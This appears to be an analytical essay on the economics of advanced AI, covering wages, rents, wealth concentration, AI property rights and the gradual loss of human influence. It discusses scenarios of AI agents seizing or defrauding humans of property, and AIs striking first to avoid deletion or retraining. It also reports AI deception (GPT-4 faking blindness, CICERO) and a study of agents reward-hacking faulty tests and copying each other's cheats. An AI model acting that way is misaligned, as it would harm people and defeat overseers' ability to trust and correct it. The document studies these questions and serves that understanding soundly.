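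The person's earnings depend on the price of an AI hour. At $2, the AI can supply gardening for 50 cents a unit, which limits the person to $1 an hour. If computing is so scarce that an AI hour is worth $20, the limit is $10. Comparative advantage ensures that some exchange is worthwhile, but not that it pays enough to live on. If somebody can copy the AI for $2 an hour, the $20 price will not last unless other uses of the computing power are equally valuable.

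Customers may also insist on a human worker. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. In Hanson's growth model, too, wages rise with world output if people spend a constant share of it on services only humans can provide. For this demand to support wages, customers must have money and keep preferring humans as the machine alternative improves. If AI systems with no interest in human priests owned most wealth, people's preferences would have little effect on wages.

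Finally, people could still support themselves if AI systems did not compete with them for the resources they need. Machines that ran on sunlight in deserts or in space might not use farmland or fresh water. This protection would disappear if solar panels became more profitable than crops on farmland.

### Good wages, but a vanishing share

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a more favourable result for wages. Its model assumes that computing power ("compute") can eventually replicate all human work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Compute and human skill are the only scarce resources in the model. Because compute has other uses, a firm will not devote it to work that people do more cheaply.

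Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which is useful but not essential to growth. Energy production and science may be bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a growing economy needs ever more of it and the number of people is limited. Some supplementary work may stay with humans indefinitely. Restrepo raises this only as a possibility, but Fortune (2026) presented it as an argument that most human work will escape automation.

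In the case where all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + C)

A worker's wage equals the amount of compute needed to replicate that person's most demanding work, multiplied by what each unit of compute adds to output. If the work takes ten units and each adds $3 an hour, the wage is $30 an hour. It stays at $30 however much the economy's compute grows. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than it would cost to replicate them, since otherwise a firm would automate their jobs.

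Labour's share of income is C / (Q + C), where Q is the economy's compute and C is the compute it would take to replicate everyone. The share is half when Q equals C, and 1 per cent when Q is 99 times C. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for the compute that civilisation might eventually have. Replicating eight billion brains would then take less than one part in 10²⁶ of that compute.

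In Hanson's em economy, by contrast, the wage share of income rises. Much of the difference comes from accounting, because Hanson counts ems' pay as wages, while Restrepo treats machines' income as a return on compute. Human workers receive a negligible share of income in both cases.

Restrepo also proves that total human wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no compute. If a small group of workers left to form a zone without AI, they could produce as much there as they did before AI. In a competitive economy, their move could not raise total output, so they must already add at least that much where they are, and their wages equal what they add.

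This is more compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model than it seems. In their basic equations, a worker after full automation earns exactly what a worker without any machines would earn. Wages collapse from a peak that machines had made possible, while Restrepo compares final wages with starting wages, not with the peak. He too finds that wages can drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only one group of workers could do, so particular groups may lose even if workers gain overall.

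The underlying disagreement is about land, energy and other inputs that people cannot multiply. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee fails if these are scarce, because a zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for them. Hanson's growth model assumes diminishing returns, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Wages fall when the number of machine workers grows but the supply of land and other scarce inputs does not. Slow construction could also lower wages for a while. Epoch AI argues that wages would fall if AI workers multiplied much faster than the factories and roads that make work productive.

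Restrepo expects AI to relieve such shortages, for example by expanding the supply of energy. That seems plausible for the early decades of an AI economy, when much of the sunlight and land would still be unused. The argument is weaker over many centuries, as growth approaches physical limits.

### Living on rent

The same scarcity that lowers wages raises rents, which is why landowners in Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" can live off the rent from a small plot leased to machines. The rent reflects what the machines could produce there, so the owner needs no skill at investing. In the numerical version of Korinek's model, the arrival of the machines raises rent from a fifth of a person's income to three-fifths. Restrepo adds that even if land were scarce enough to lower wages, wages and rents together would still rise.

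How much this is worth depends on the share of income that goes to natural resources. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts that share at about 5 per cent of world income today. If it stayed there while total output grew a hundredfold, resource rents would be five times today's world income. If everybody owned an equal part, each person could live on five times today's average income without working.

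Ownership is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which is a poor substitute for productive land. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel argue that most of a cheap house's value comes from the building and the people who live nearby, neither of which helps run robot factories.

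Land also protects its owner against rising food prices in a way that shares don't. If rising demand for land makes food expensive, the rent from a field rises too, and the owner can grow food on it as a last resort. A tenant faces the higher prices without the extra income. Rent could therefore support a whole population if most families kept some land and if AI agents and governments respected their titles, but it wouldn't help families that had sold their land a generation earlier.

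Trammell and Patel expect the share of income that goes to owners of natural resources as rent to stay low for a long time, then presumably to approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Until then, most income would come from machines and other capital that people can produce more of, so the distribution of wealth would depend mainly on who saves and invests.

### Why the thriftiest owners pull ahead

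In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated capital, each piece of it earned less, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Workers became more productive and their wages rose, which kept capital's share of income from growing without limit.

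That correction stops working when machines can operate the hammers. Extra capital can then be used without extra workers, so its return need not fall and its owners can reinvest indefinitely. Their share of income approaches 100 per cent. If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no losses, inequality would at least level off. In an example from Trammell and Patel, it does so at 0.95 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

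People do not save alike, however. Suppose that one group owns 1 per cent of all wealth and that its wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 9 per cent. After t years the group's share is

0.01 × 1.10ᵗ / (0.01 × 1.10ᵗ + 0.99 × 1.09ᵗ)

| Years | Group's share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 250 | 9% |
| 500 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The group's share of wealth seems to change little in the first century, but the group later comes to own most of the wealth. Differences in spending alone could cause this. If everyone's investments returned 12 per cent a year, and the group spent 2 points of this while others spent 3, the group's wealth would grow by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 9. Economies are unlikely to grow this fast for 500 years, but the result depends mostly on the gap between the two rates. With growth of 2 and 1 per cent, the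 group would own 58 per cent of the wealth after 500 years.

Everyone else also becomes immensely richer in this calculation, so a falling share need not mean poverty. A smaller share matters most for things whose supply is fixed. A family whose wealth has grown a thousandfold can still be outbid for a home by the sea by one whose wealth has grown a millionfold.

Higher returns can widen the gap further. Some of the fastest-growing companies accept money only from large private investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. The ability to take risks also helps, up to a point. A bet with equal chances of adding 60 per cent or removing 50 per cent gains 5 per cent on average, but somebody who staked everything each time would typically lose about 11 per cent a round, because one win and one loss leave only 80 per cent of the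 money. Staking a sixth each time gives typical growth of 0.4 per cent a round, the highest possible long-run rate for this bet. This is the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel show that, among people with the same saving habits and opportunities, those who invest in roughly this way end up with almost all the wealth.

Countries face a similar divergence. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment and putting cheap labour to better use. If labour no longer matters, they lose that advantage, and only those with valuable natural resources keep some chance of catching up. Families could not catch up through work either. In the past, an heir who squandered a fortune could start again with a job, but in a fully automated economy that heir's descendants might stay relatively poor forever.

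Capital replacing labour would not by itself concentrate wealth in a few hands. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour's share will fall from the claim that a global capital tax is needed to contain inequality. Labour's share could fall to zero while everyone held an equal stake in the same investment fund. Extreme concentration requires differences in saving or returns that persist for centuries, and few families have sustained them. Wars, taxes and extravagant heirs have broken up most great fortunes. Trammell and Patel reply that the rich may increasingly use trusts to prevent their heirs from spending the capital.

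AI agents that owned property might be better at this than any family. They would have no children to divide an estate among, and it may be easier to bind them to a fixed savings plan. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay adds that AI systems would understand new kinds of investment better than people do, and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Even if AI agents started with only 0.01 per cent of all wealth and took nothing from anyone, they would own half of it after about 198 years if their wealth grew by 10 per cent a year and people's grew by 5 per cent.

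## Would AI agents respect human property?

People who live on rents and dividends depend on everyone else to leave their property alone. If AI agents did nearly all the work and owned most of the wealth, they might also be able to take what humans own without consent or payment. Several writers argue that AI agents would hold back out of self-interest, because the same laws would protect their own property. This is plausible if there are many different AI agents that developed within the human economy, but much less so if they can treat humans as a separate class of owner, since they could then rob people at little risk to themselves.

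### Law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that people with no skills left to sell should mainly want robots that respect property, under the same law that the robots use among themselves. He compared them to someone choosing a country to retire to, who looks for friends, low prices and safety from thieves, and cares much less about what the inhabitants tell pollsters about their values. Hanson thought that his students and the experts at a workshop had both missed this. When he asked the students what kind of robots they would want in future, most chose weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. The experts accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values.

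An early reply on the forum LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that an AI wanting above all to please you would be far better than one that merely traded with you. That is true if somebody can build such an AI and keep it that way, and law is the fallback if nobody can. But Hanson's post does not explain why robots would keep the same law for themselves and humans once humans had nothing to offer.

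### Assadi's argument

Guive Assadi tries to explain this in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He defended his answer in a February 2026 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers, so his employer profits from AI progress, whose dangers he considers manageable.

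He would give rights only to AI systems whose goals stay consistent from one situation to the next, which in his view excluded the models of early 2026. Such systems could refuse work, demand wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own. People would no longer own the AIs, but they could keep their land and their shares, including shares in the companies that build AIs. The argument then runs as follows:

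1. AI agents enter the economy gradually, while they still need people for some work, so they start out under human property law.
2. They save and invest, and come to own property that this law protects.
3. Better AIs eventually replace each generation of AIs, whose members then live on what they own, as people do.
4. Expropriating humans because they are no longer useful would show all other owners what might happen to them when they stop being useful.
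5. AIs that expect to become obsolete therefore have reason to resist, and stronger AIs that employ them or trade with them have reason not to provoke them.

AI agents could have a reason to respect human property even if they neither liked people nor needed anything from them. On the AXRP podcast, Assadi imagined three types of AI with different levels of ability. If humans lost everything because they were the weakest, the least able AIs would notice that they were now in that position and could be next. Even an AI that was sure of its own safety could end up worse off, because owners who fear losing their property work and invest less, which leaves less to buy.

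Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. Seizing the property would gain those states about $3,000 per resident. Assadi grants that other Americans' concern for Alaskans plays some part in preventing this, but he thinks the main deterrent is the economic damage that would follow once every owner feared being next.

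The gain to AI agents would also be modest if people owned only a little. Suppose that people own a share h of all wealth, and that AI agents divide it in proportion to what each already has. If the precedent creates a probability q that an agent will later lose everything, its expected wealth becomes

(1 − q) / (1 − h)

times what it was before. The agent comes out ahead only if q is smaller than h. When people own 5 per cent of everything, an added risk above 5 per cent makes the theft a bad bet. When they own 0.01 per cent, an added risk above one in 10,000 is enough. A shrinking human share of wealth would therefore give AI agents less reason to take the rest, provided that taking it really did put their own property at risk.

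Assadi cites war communism as evidence of how much damage expropriation can do. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, seized farm produce from peasants and suppressed private trade. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their population. These figures cannot isolate the effect of expropriation, because Russia had just fought a world war and was in a civil war. The Bolsheviks also took grain from the people who grew it, and peasants who expect to lose their harvest plant less. Robbing a human rentier would not remove a worker from the economy, so any damage would have to come from the fear it caused among other owners.

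A single AI that could do everything by itself would have no such fear, and Assadi accepts that it would have no reason to respect property. Such a system might appear if AI software improved itself at an accelerating pace. That depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thought past data made the two about equally likely. He still guessed that the chance of such acceleration was only 5 to 10 per cent, because it would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips and without new data from outside. On the podcast, his guess for the overall risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement was roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

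Companies may also have little reason to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi replied that they could train it to hand over much of its pay, or that the law could give them a stake in its income. Filan pointed out that a company capable of that training could probably train an AI to do whatever else people wanted, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi agreed, but he expects the values of AIs to drift over generations, and property law would have to protect people once training no longer did.

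### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) recommends similar rights for a different reason. It models humans and AIs as two players in a game. Under current law, a company may delete or retrain an AI that pursues its own goals, so such an AI has reason to strike first, and people who foresee this have reason to act before it does. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

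| Before rights | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

A side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

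A law against deleting AIs would not reliably solve the problem, because it helps AIs only by making humans worse off. Suppose humans make AIs work for them and the AIs obey. The AIs need a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to revolting, and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Both can be satisfied if they have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have only 3,999.

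Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then, for instance, design a vaccine in return for computing time, which can benefit both sides. Each exchange earns each side only 3, but trade can continue, whereas an attack can happen only once. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001.

| After rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
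|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Both sides now do best if they keep the peace, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth V to each side, trading is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will also trade is above 1,000 / (V − 4,000). This threshold is 50 per cent if V is 6,000 and about 17 per cent if V is 10,000. Granting AIs rights could help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

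The players must also be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and write too optimistically that including it would generally just require more exchanges. If each exchange counts for only a fraction d of the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. The players could therefore discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year if they traded daily, but only 0.7 per cent if they traded monthly. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that peace depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize.

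It also depends on humans having something to sell. They can sell land and other resources only once, and Salib and Goldstein concede that their approach fails if human labour has no value to AIs after that. Comparative advantage might keep human labour valuable for longer, especially if AIs are short of chips, which people can live without. If AIs are short of energy, they would do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Assadi's argument applies to a world in which people already live entirely off what they own and no AI would hire them.

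Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment that fits his version better than theirs. Researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and these people became more likely to vote for peace. They had gained a stake in assets that conflict could damage, though nobody on the other side had hired them. Still, voting differently is a much smaller change than lastingly refusing to rob a group that cannot defend itself.

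### Owners who contribute nothing

On the podcast, Filan doubted that the usual reasons for property rights apply to idle owners. Secure property encourages people to work and invest, but that matters only if they do useful work. AIs could take everything from idle humans and still assure each other that anyone who worked would keep their property.

Assadi replied that this rule is bad for anyone who will eventually stop working. An A-type AI that is useful today will one day live on its savings, in the same position the humans were in. He added that weak groups have often used insurgency to make conquest expensive, though his argument did not depend on this.

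His reply works only if an AI cares what happens to its savings after it becomes obsolete. A "paperclip maximiser", the stock example of an AI with one strange goal, would care because its savings could still buy paperclips, but an AI that wanted only to finish its present task would not. An AI that could pass its savings to a more capable successor with the same goal would also have little to fear, since the property would never belong to an idle owner. Filan also noted that developers would rather build AIs with no wish to retire.

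Assadi argues that respect for property does not depend on a human instinct that AIs might lack. Hunter-gatherers commonly have to share what they kill, and groups have ridiculed, shunned and even murdered skilled hunters who refused. Modern societies protect property because doing so helps large numbers of strangers cooperate. AIs could respect property for the same reason, but they could also stop if they found a rule that suited them better.

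### A line between humans and AIs

Assadi doubts that AIs would settle on a rule that protected only their own property. Most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and if humans and AIs worked in the same organisations, alliances might include both. He thinks denying AIs rights is more likely to unite them against humans. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of all the French.

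People have drawn this kind of line against other animals. Assadi argues that this is because we cannot make an ant understand an offer. If we could, we might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes. Humans do understand offers, even if more capable AIs use arrangements that humans cannot follow. Assadi compares humans in this position to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may know nothing about Amazon's legal structure but has no reason to fear that Amazon will seize his stall. The comparison leaves out the government, whose courts and police restrain Amazon, and the seller would be less secure if Amazon ran them.

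Filan answered that animals do seem to understand not wanting to die, and that people kill pigs anyway, without worrying about the example they set for future AIs. Assadi replied that pigs do not themselves follow a rule against killing. He also said that most people have never thought about how later AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression is that they are more often vegetarian than the general population but that most still eat meat. If he is right, the fear of setting a bad precedent has little effect on many of the people most familiar with it.

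### Coordination and endless upgrades

AIs might cooperate so well that they no longer need property law to keep the peace among themselves. Filan pointed out that developers can record an AI's training data and examine its network, which might let AIs verify each other in ways that humans cannot. Language alone sets humans far apart from other animals, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every major aid to cooperation.

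Assadi argues that even perfectly rational parties may struggle to coordinate, because they may have reason to hide what they know and cannot easily commit to future actions. Sharing code would not solve these problems, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. The parties could jointly build an AI to enforce their agreement, a "treaty bot", but one of them might hide a back door in it. Assadi also expects some AIs to coordinate better than others, so the less skilled would again have reason to fear becoming the next victims.

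These are good reasons to expect imperfect coordination, but a robbery can succeed anyway. Human armies and cartels have taken a great deal from other people even though their members distrusted each other, kept secrets and broke promises.

Obsolescence might also end if AIs could upgrade themselves indefinitely or if technology reached its physical limits. Assadi asked why people could not then upgrade too, perhaps as brain emulations. He suggested that changing fashions could make some AIs obsolete even after there were no scientific discoveries left to make.

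Filan then considered an economy in which the best AIs never become obsolete and do 60 per cent of the work, lesser AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. Assadi thought that if the best AIs robbed the humans, the lesser ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the best AIs could rob the lesser AIs too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which makes conquest more tempting for them than for humans. Assadi answered that lesser AIs might destroy their computers before giving them up, and that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for some repetitive jobs.

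Both regarded the future security of computers as an open question. Even if lesser AIs could defend themselves in this way, humans would benefit only if those AIs treated an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

### Taking only part

Assadi stresses that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. According to a source Assadi cites, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. But the Spanish wanted rulers whom people would obey, and the Mongols wanted taxpayers, so these examples support Salib and Goldstein's argument, which relies on humans being useful, more than Assadi's claim that owners would be safe even if they were useless.

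Filan asked whether AIs might rationally take some human property and leave the rest. Assadi accepted that they might. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming and, under pressure, give up the land they no longer needed. Assadi says this farming might have needed a tenth of their land. He considers the plan economically rational, though he does not call it just. Even if AIs have property rights, he expects wars and revolutions in which some owners lose property.

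An example from Salib and Goldstein helps show why peace alone would not protect existing owners. A war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If humans had only a 1 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 0.8 per cent from a war and the AIs 79.2 per cent, so a peaceful settlement could leave humans with anything between 0.8 and 20.8 per cent. If they had owned 30 per cent, they would lose almost a third of it even in the best case. After centuries of growth, the remainder might still support everyone in comfort, but only if the AIs did not demand more later.

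### The Tasmanians and the Cherokee

The British colonisation of Tasmania is Assadi's clearest case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and in Assadi's account its small population gradually lost many technologies, though scholars dispute how many. Europeans arrived around 1800 and found no central authority to negotiate with. Scattered killings on both sides grew into a brief colonial war. The colonists then moved the few survivors to a penal colony on another island, where they gradually died. A small community descends from Tasmanian women and the seal hunters who took them as wives.

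Assadi notes that the technological gap was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Under his proposal, AIs and humans would share one before the gap between them grew that wide. But the Tasmanians faced both problems at once, so their fate cannot show whether a shared legal system would have saved them despite the gap.

The Cherokee are a better test. They had treaties with the US government, had taken up modern agriculture and had a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land in Georgia anyway. President Andrew Jackson's administration then abandoned the treaties and sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma.

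Assadi calls this irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and so made later wars worse. That may be true for the United States as a whole, but the settlers who took the land did not bear most of the consequences. Assadi sees this problem with AI companies, which can profit from AIs without rights while everyone shares the risk of a revolt. An AI agent that robbed people could likewise keep the gains while others suffered most of the damage. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, an agent with 1 per cent of all wealth seized the humans' 5 per cent for itself. It would have six times as much as before, and would come out ahead unless its risk of losing everything rose above 83 per cent.

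These seizures also did not make British or American landowners generally fear for their own farms, because they could see who was a target. This is strong evidence against the idea that expropriating one group necessarily frightens every other owner.

Confiscating one group's property can also hurt the people who do business with that group. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of wealthy merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. Anyone who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not recover it, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants, according to Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote. Those foreigners were already losing money, whether or not they feared being targeted next. Similarly, if AI agents had lent money to people, leased land from them and invested in the same companies, robbing people would immediately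 hurt many AIs.

### Tricking people out of their property

AI agents could also obtain human property with the owner's agreement, for instance by persuading people to sell too cheaply, sign bad contracts or trust a dishonest adviser. AI systems have already deceived people to reach a goal. Salib and Goldstein describe how GPT-4 pretended to be blind during safety testing so that a hired worker would help it pass a test meant to keep out bots. CICERO, a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, made alliances with human players and then broke them. The false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs experiment are another example.

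Assadi's argument is weaker for fraud than for confiscation. Confiscation may alarm every owner, but an AI that saw a family lose its land through a cleverly worded contract would have little reason to feel threatened unless it expected more capable AIs to fool it too. The ice cream seller can keep a stall because he understands what it means to own one. But over centuries, more and more wealth may take forms that people do not understand, and they would have to rely on AI advisers to manage it.

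Assadi suggested that an accurate simulation of a possible business partner could reveal whether that person would commit fraud. A swindler could use the same technique to find out which false promise a customer would believe.

Laws against fraud would help if courts could keep up with new methods. Trusts could give stronger protection by preventing people from selling their land or spending their capital. Nobody could then trick a family into selling its land, but the family also could not exchange it for something it would rather have.

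### Would the first theft lead to more?

Filan suggested that one AI robbing humans could set off a chain reaction. Even if robbery were irrational, each AI might have a small chance of trying it, perhaps 0.5 per cent, and one success would make the next attempt more likely. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and replied that AIs might police each other.

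*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on how misconduct spreads. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running on a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

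| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record and a notice that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of the time compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

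Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents in each network. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Overall cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when the honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

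These experiments can show very little about property. Assadi's argument is about owners who refrain from theft because they could be the next victims, but the agents owned nothing, stole nothing and could not be robbed later. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test they could not pass honestly, so some of the copying may have occurred more because the method was useful than because a norm had weakened.

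The results on warnings are the most relevant to Assadi's hope that AIs would police each other. After an honest agent's warning, 20 per cent cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent if it had. If property norms worked similarly, which nobody has shown, AIs would have to respond to a theft before any authority recognised the thief as the new owner. A closer test would give AI agents savings that earn an income, make the weaker agents obsolete over time, and let the others vote on whether to confiscate the obsolete agents' property.

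### Which premises carry the argument

Assadi's argument requires many AIs with separate interests, and progress slow enough for them to become owners under human law. These conditions prevent a single system from taking everything, but they do not stop a coalition from doing so. The argument does not require human labour or AIs that care about people.

The most important premise is that AI owners would see an attack on human property as a danger to their own. If they can tell human owners apart as easily as settlers could tell Cherokee land from their own, the added risk q is close to zero, and even a tiny human share is worth taking. People would be safer if they and AI agents owned shares in the same funds under the same kind of title, so that nobody could confiscate the human part without damaging the rest. Laws that protect humans from fraud by giving them special trustees or forbidding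 them to sell their land make human property easier to single out, because they create a list of which property is human.

The other essential premise is that a thief would lose enough from stealing to be deterred. An AI may value secure property rights and still gain by violating them itself, so someone has to punish the first theft. Assadi expects other AIs to have an interest in punishing it. Humans could rely on their own courts and police to do so only if humans still controlled those institutions.

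## Would people still steer the economy and the state?

Even if AI agents respected human property, people could lose most of their influence over the economy and the government. Elections would be their main protection, because voters can tax and regulate whoever owns the AI systems. But an election matters only if soldiers, police and officials act on the result. People do these jobs today and can refuse illegal orders. If AI systems did this work, human influence would depend on whom those systems obeyed.

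### What institutions need people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the pessimistic case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People deliberately steer economies and states by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions can't run without their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence disappears once AI does the work, and that votes and purchases then count for less too.

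People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies build houses and grow food. If AI systems earned the money or decided how to spend it, companies would increasingly serve other purposes. People might grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which would be a relative loss, or they could suffer an absolute loss and no longer be able to afford necessities.

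States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make governments more responsive. Even autocrats need some public acceptance, and tax offices rely on most people paying without being forced. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from workers and a tenth of them stop working, it loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If it gets only 1 per cent from workers, the same strike costs it 0.1 per cent.

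Culture has depended on people too, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produced most news, stories and arguments, ideas that harmed people could keep spreading without healthy, productive people to pass them on. The researcher Tom Davidson, who criticises much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, considers this a great point.

When people lose influence in one of these areas, their influence in the others can weaken too. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying. A government that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to resist them, and AI-written media can persuade voters that the change is natural. All of this can happen without an AI system plotting to take power. Protecting people in one area can also make them more dependent on another. People who live on state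 payments because they can no longer earn wages have nothing to fall back on if the state stops paying.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that today's institutions serve people well enough to be a sound baseline for the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A country that was pushing most of its people out of work might face strikes, sabotage or war, any of which could halt AI development while people still had some power.

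### The case for markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib give the fullest reply in *Liberalism Forever*. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, even with advanced AI and settlements in space. In an interview about the paper, they treat this as a "null hypothesis", a starting assumption that others would need good reasons to reject.

Their first argument for markets is that people have knowledge they can't put into words. Shoppers may be unable to describe what they want, but they reveal it when they choose among real products at real prices. An AI planner could process far more data than the Soviet planners did, but it would still have to get this information from people. Their second argument is that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Even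 a perfect planner couldn't improve on that. If the result is unfair, governments can correct it by moving money from rich to poor.

This shows that markets can be efficient, but not that they would serve people. Machines can be customers too, as Korinek's model shows. A market could be efficient while supplying AI agents with what they wanted and people with almost nothing. Human influence would then depend on who had the money, which is largely a political question.

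Goldstein and Salib examine five arguments for democracy and concede that one may weaken. This is the argument that large electorates can pool many people's judgements, which would matter less if AI made individual predictions very accurate. The other four are that democracy makes leaders provide public goods, reduces the risk of revolution, corrects mistakes and helps groups with different values to compromise. Voters can correct mistakes without knowing the best policy, as long as they notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge.

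Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Instead, wages rose and democratic governments built welfare states. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that governments built these welfare states to stave off socialist revolution, and that elites supported public schools and health care because industry needed capable workers. If Carvalho is right, the comparison with Marx is a poor guide to a future in which industry no longer needs workers and governments no longer fear revolution.

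### Who would buy, and who would pay the taxes?

Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxes on AI could keep people from starving but doubt that such taxes would preserve much else. Goldstein and Salib reply that mass unemployment would make most voters, rather than only a poor minority, want redistribution. With enough redistribution, people would remain the main customers, and companies would keep making what people wanted even if AI did all the work.

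People's influence over the economy would depend on the share of output transferred to them. If AI companies produced 1,000 units and the government taxed 400 of them to give to the public, people would direct 40 per cent of spending. If output grew tenfold at the same tax rate, they would be ten times richer but would still direct 40 per cent. Such growth could make them richer even if the tax rate fell, so voters might not notice their influence shrinking.

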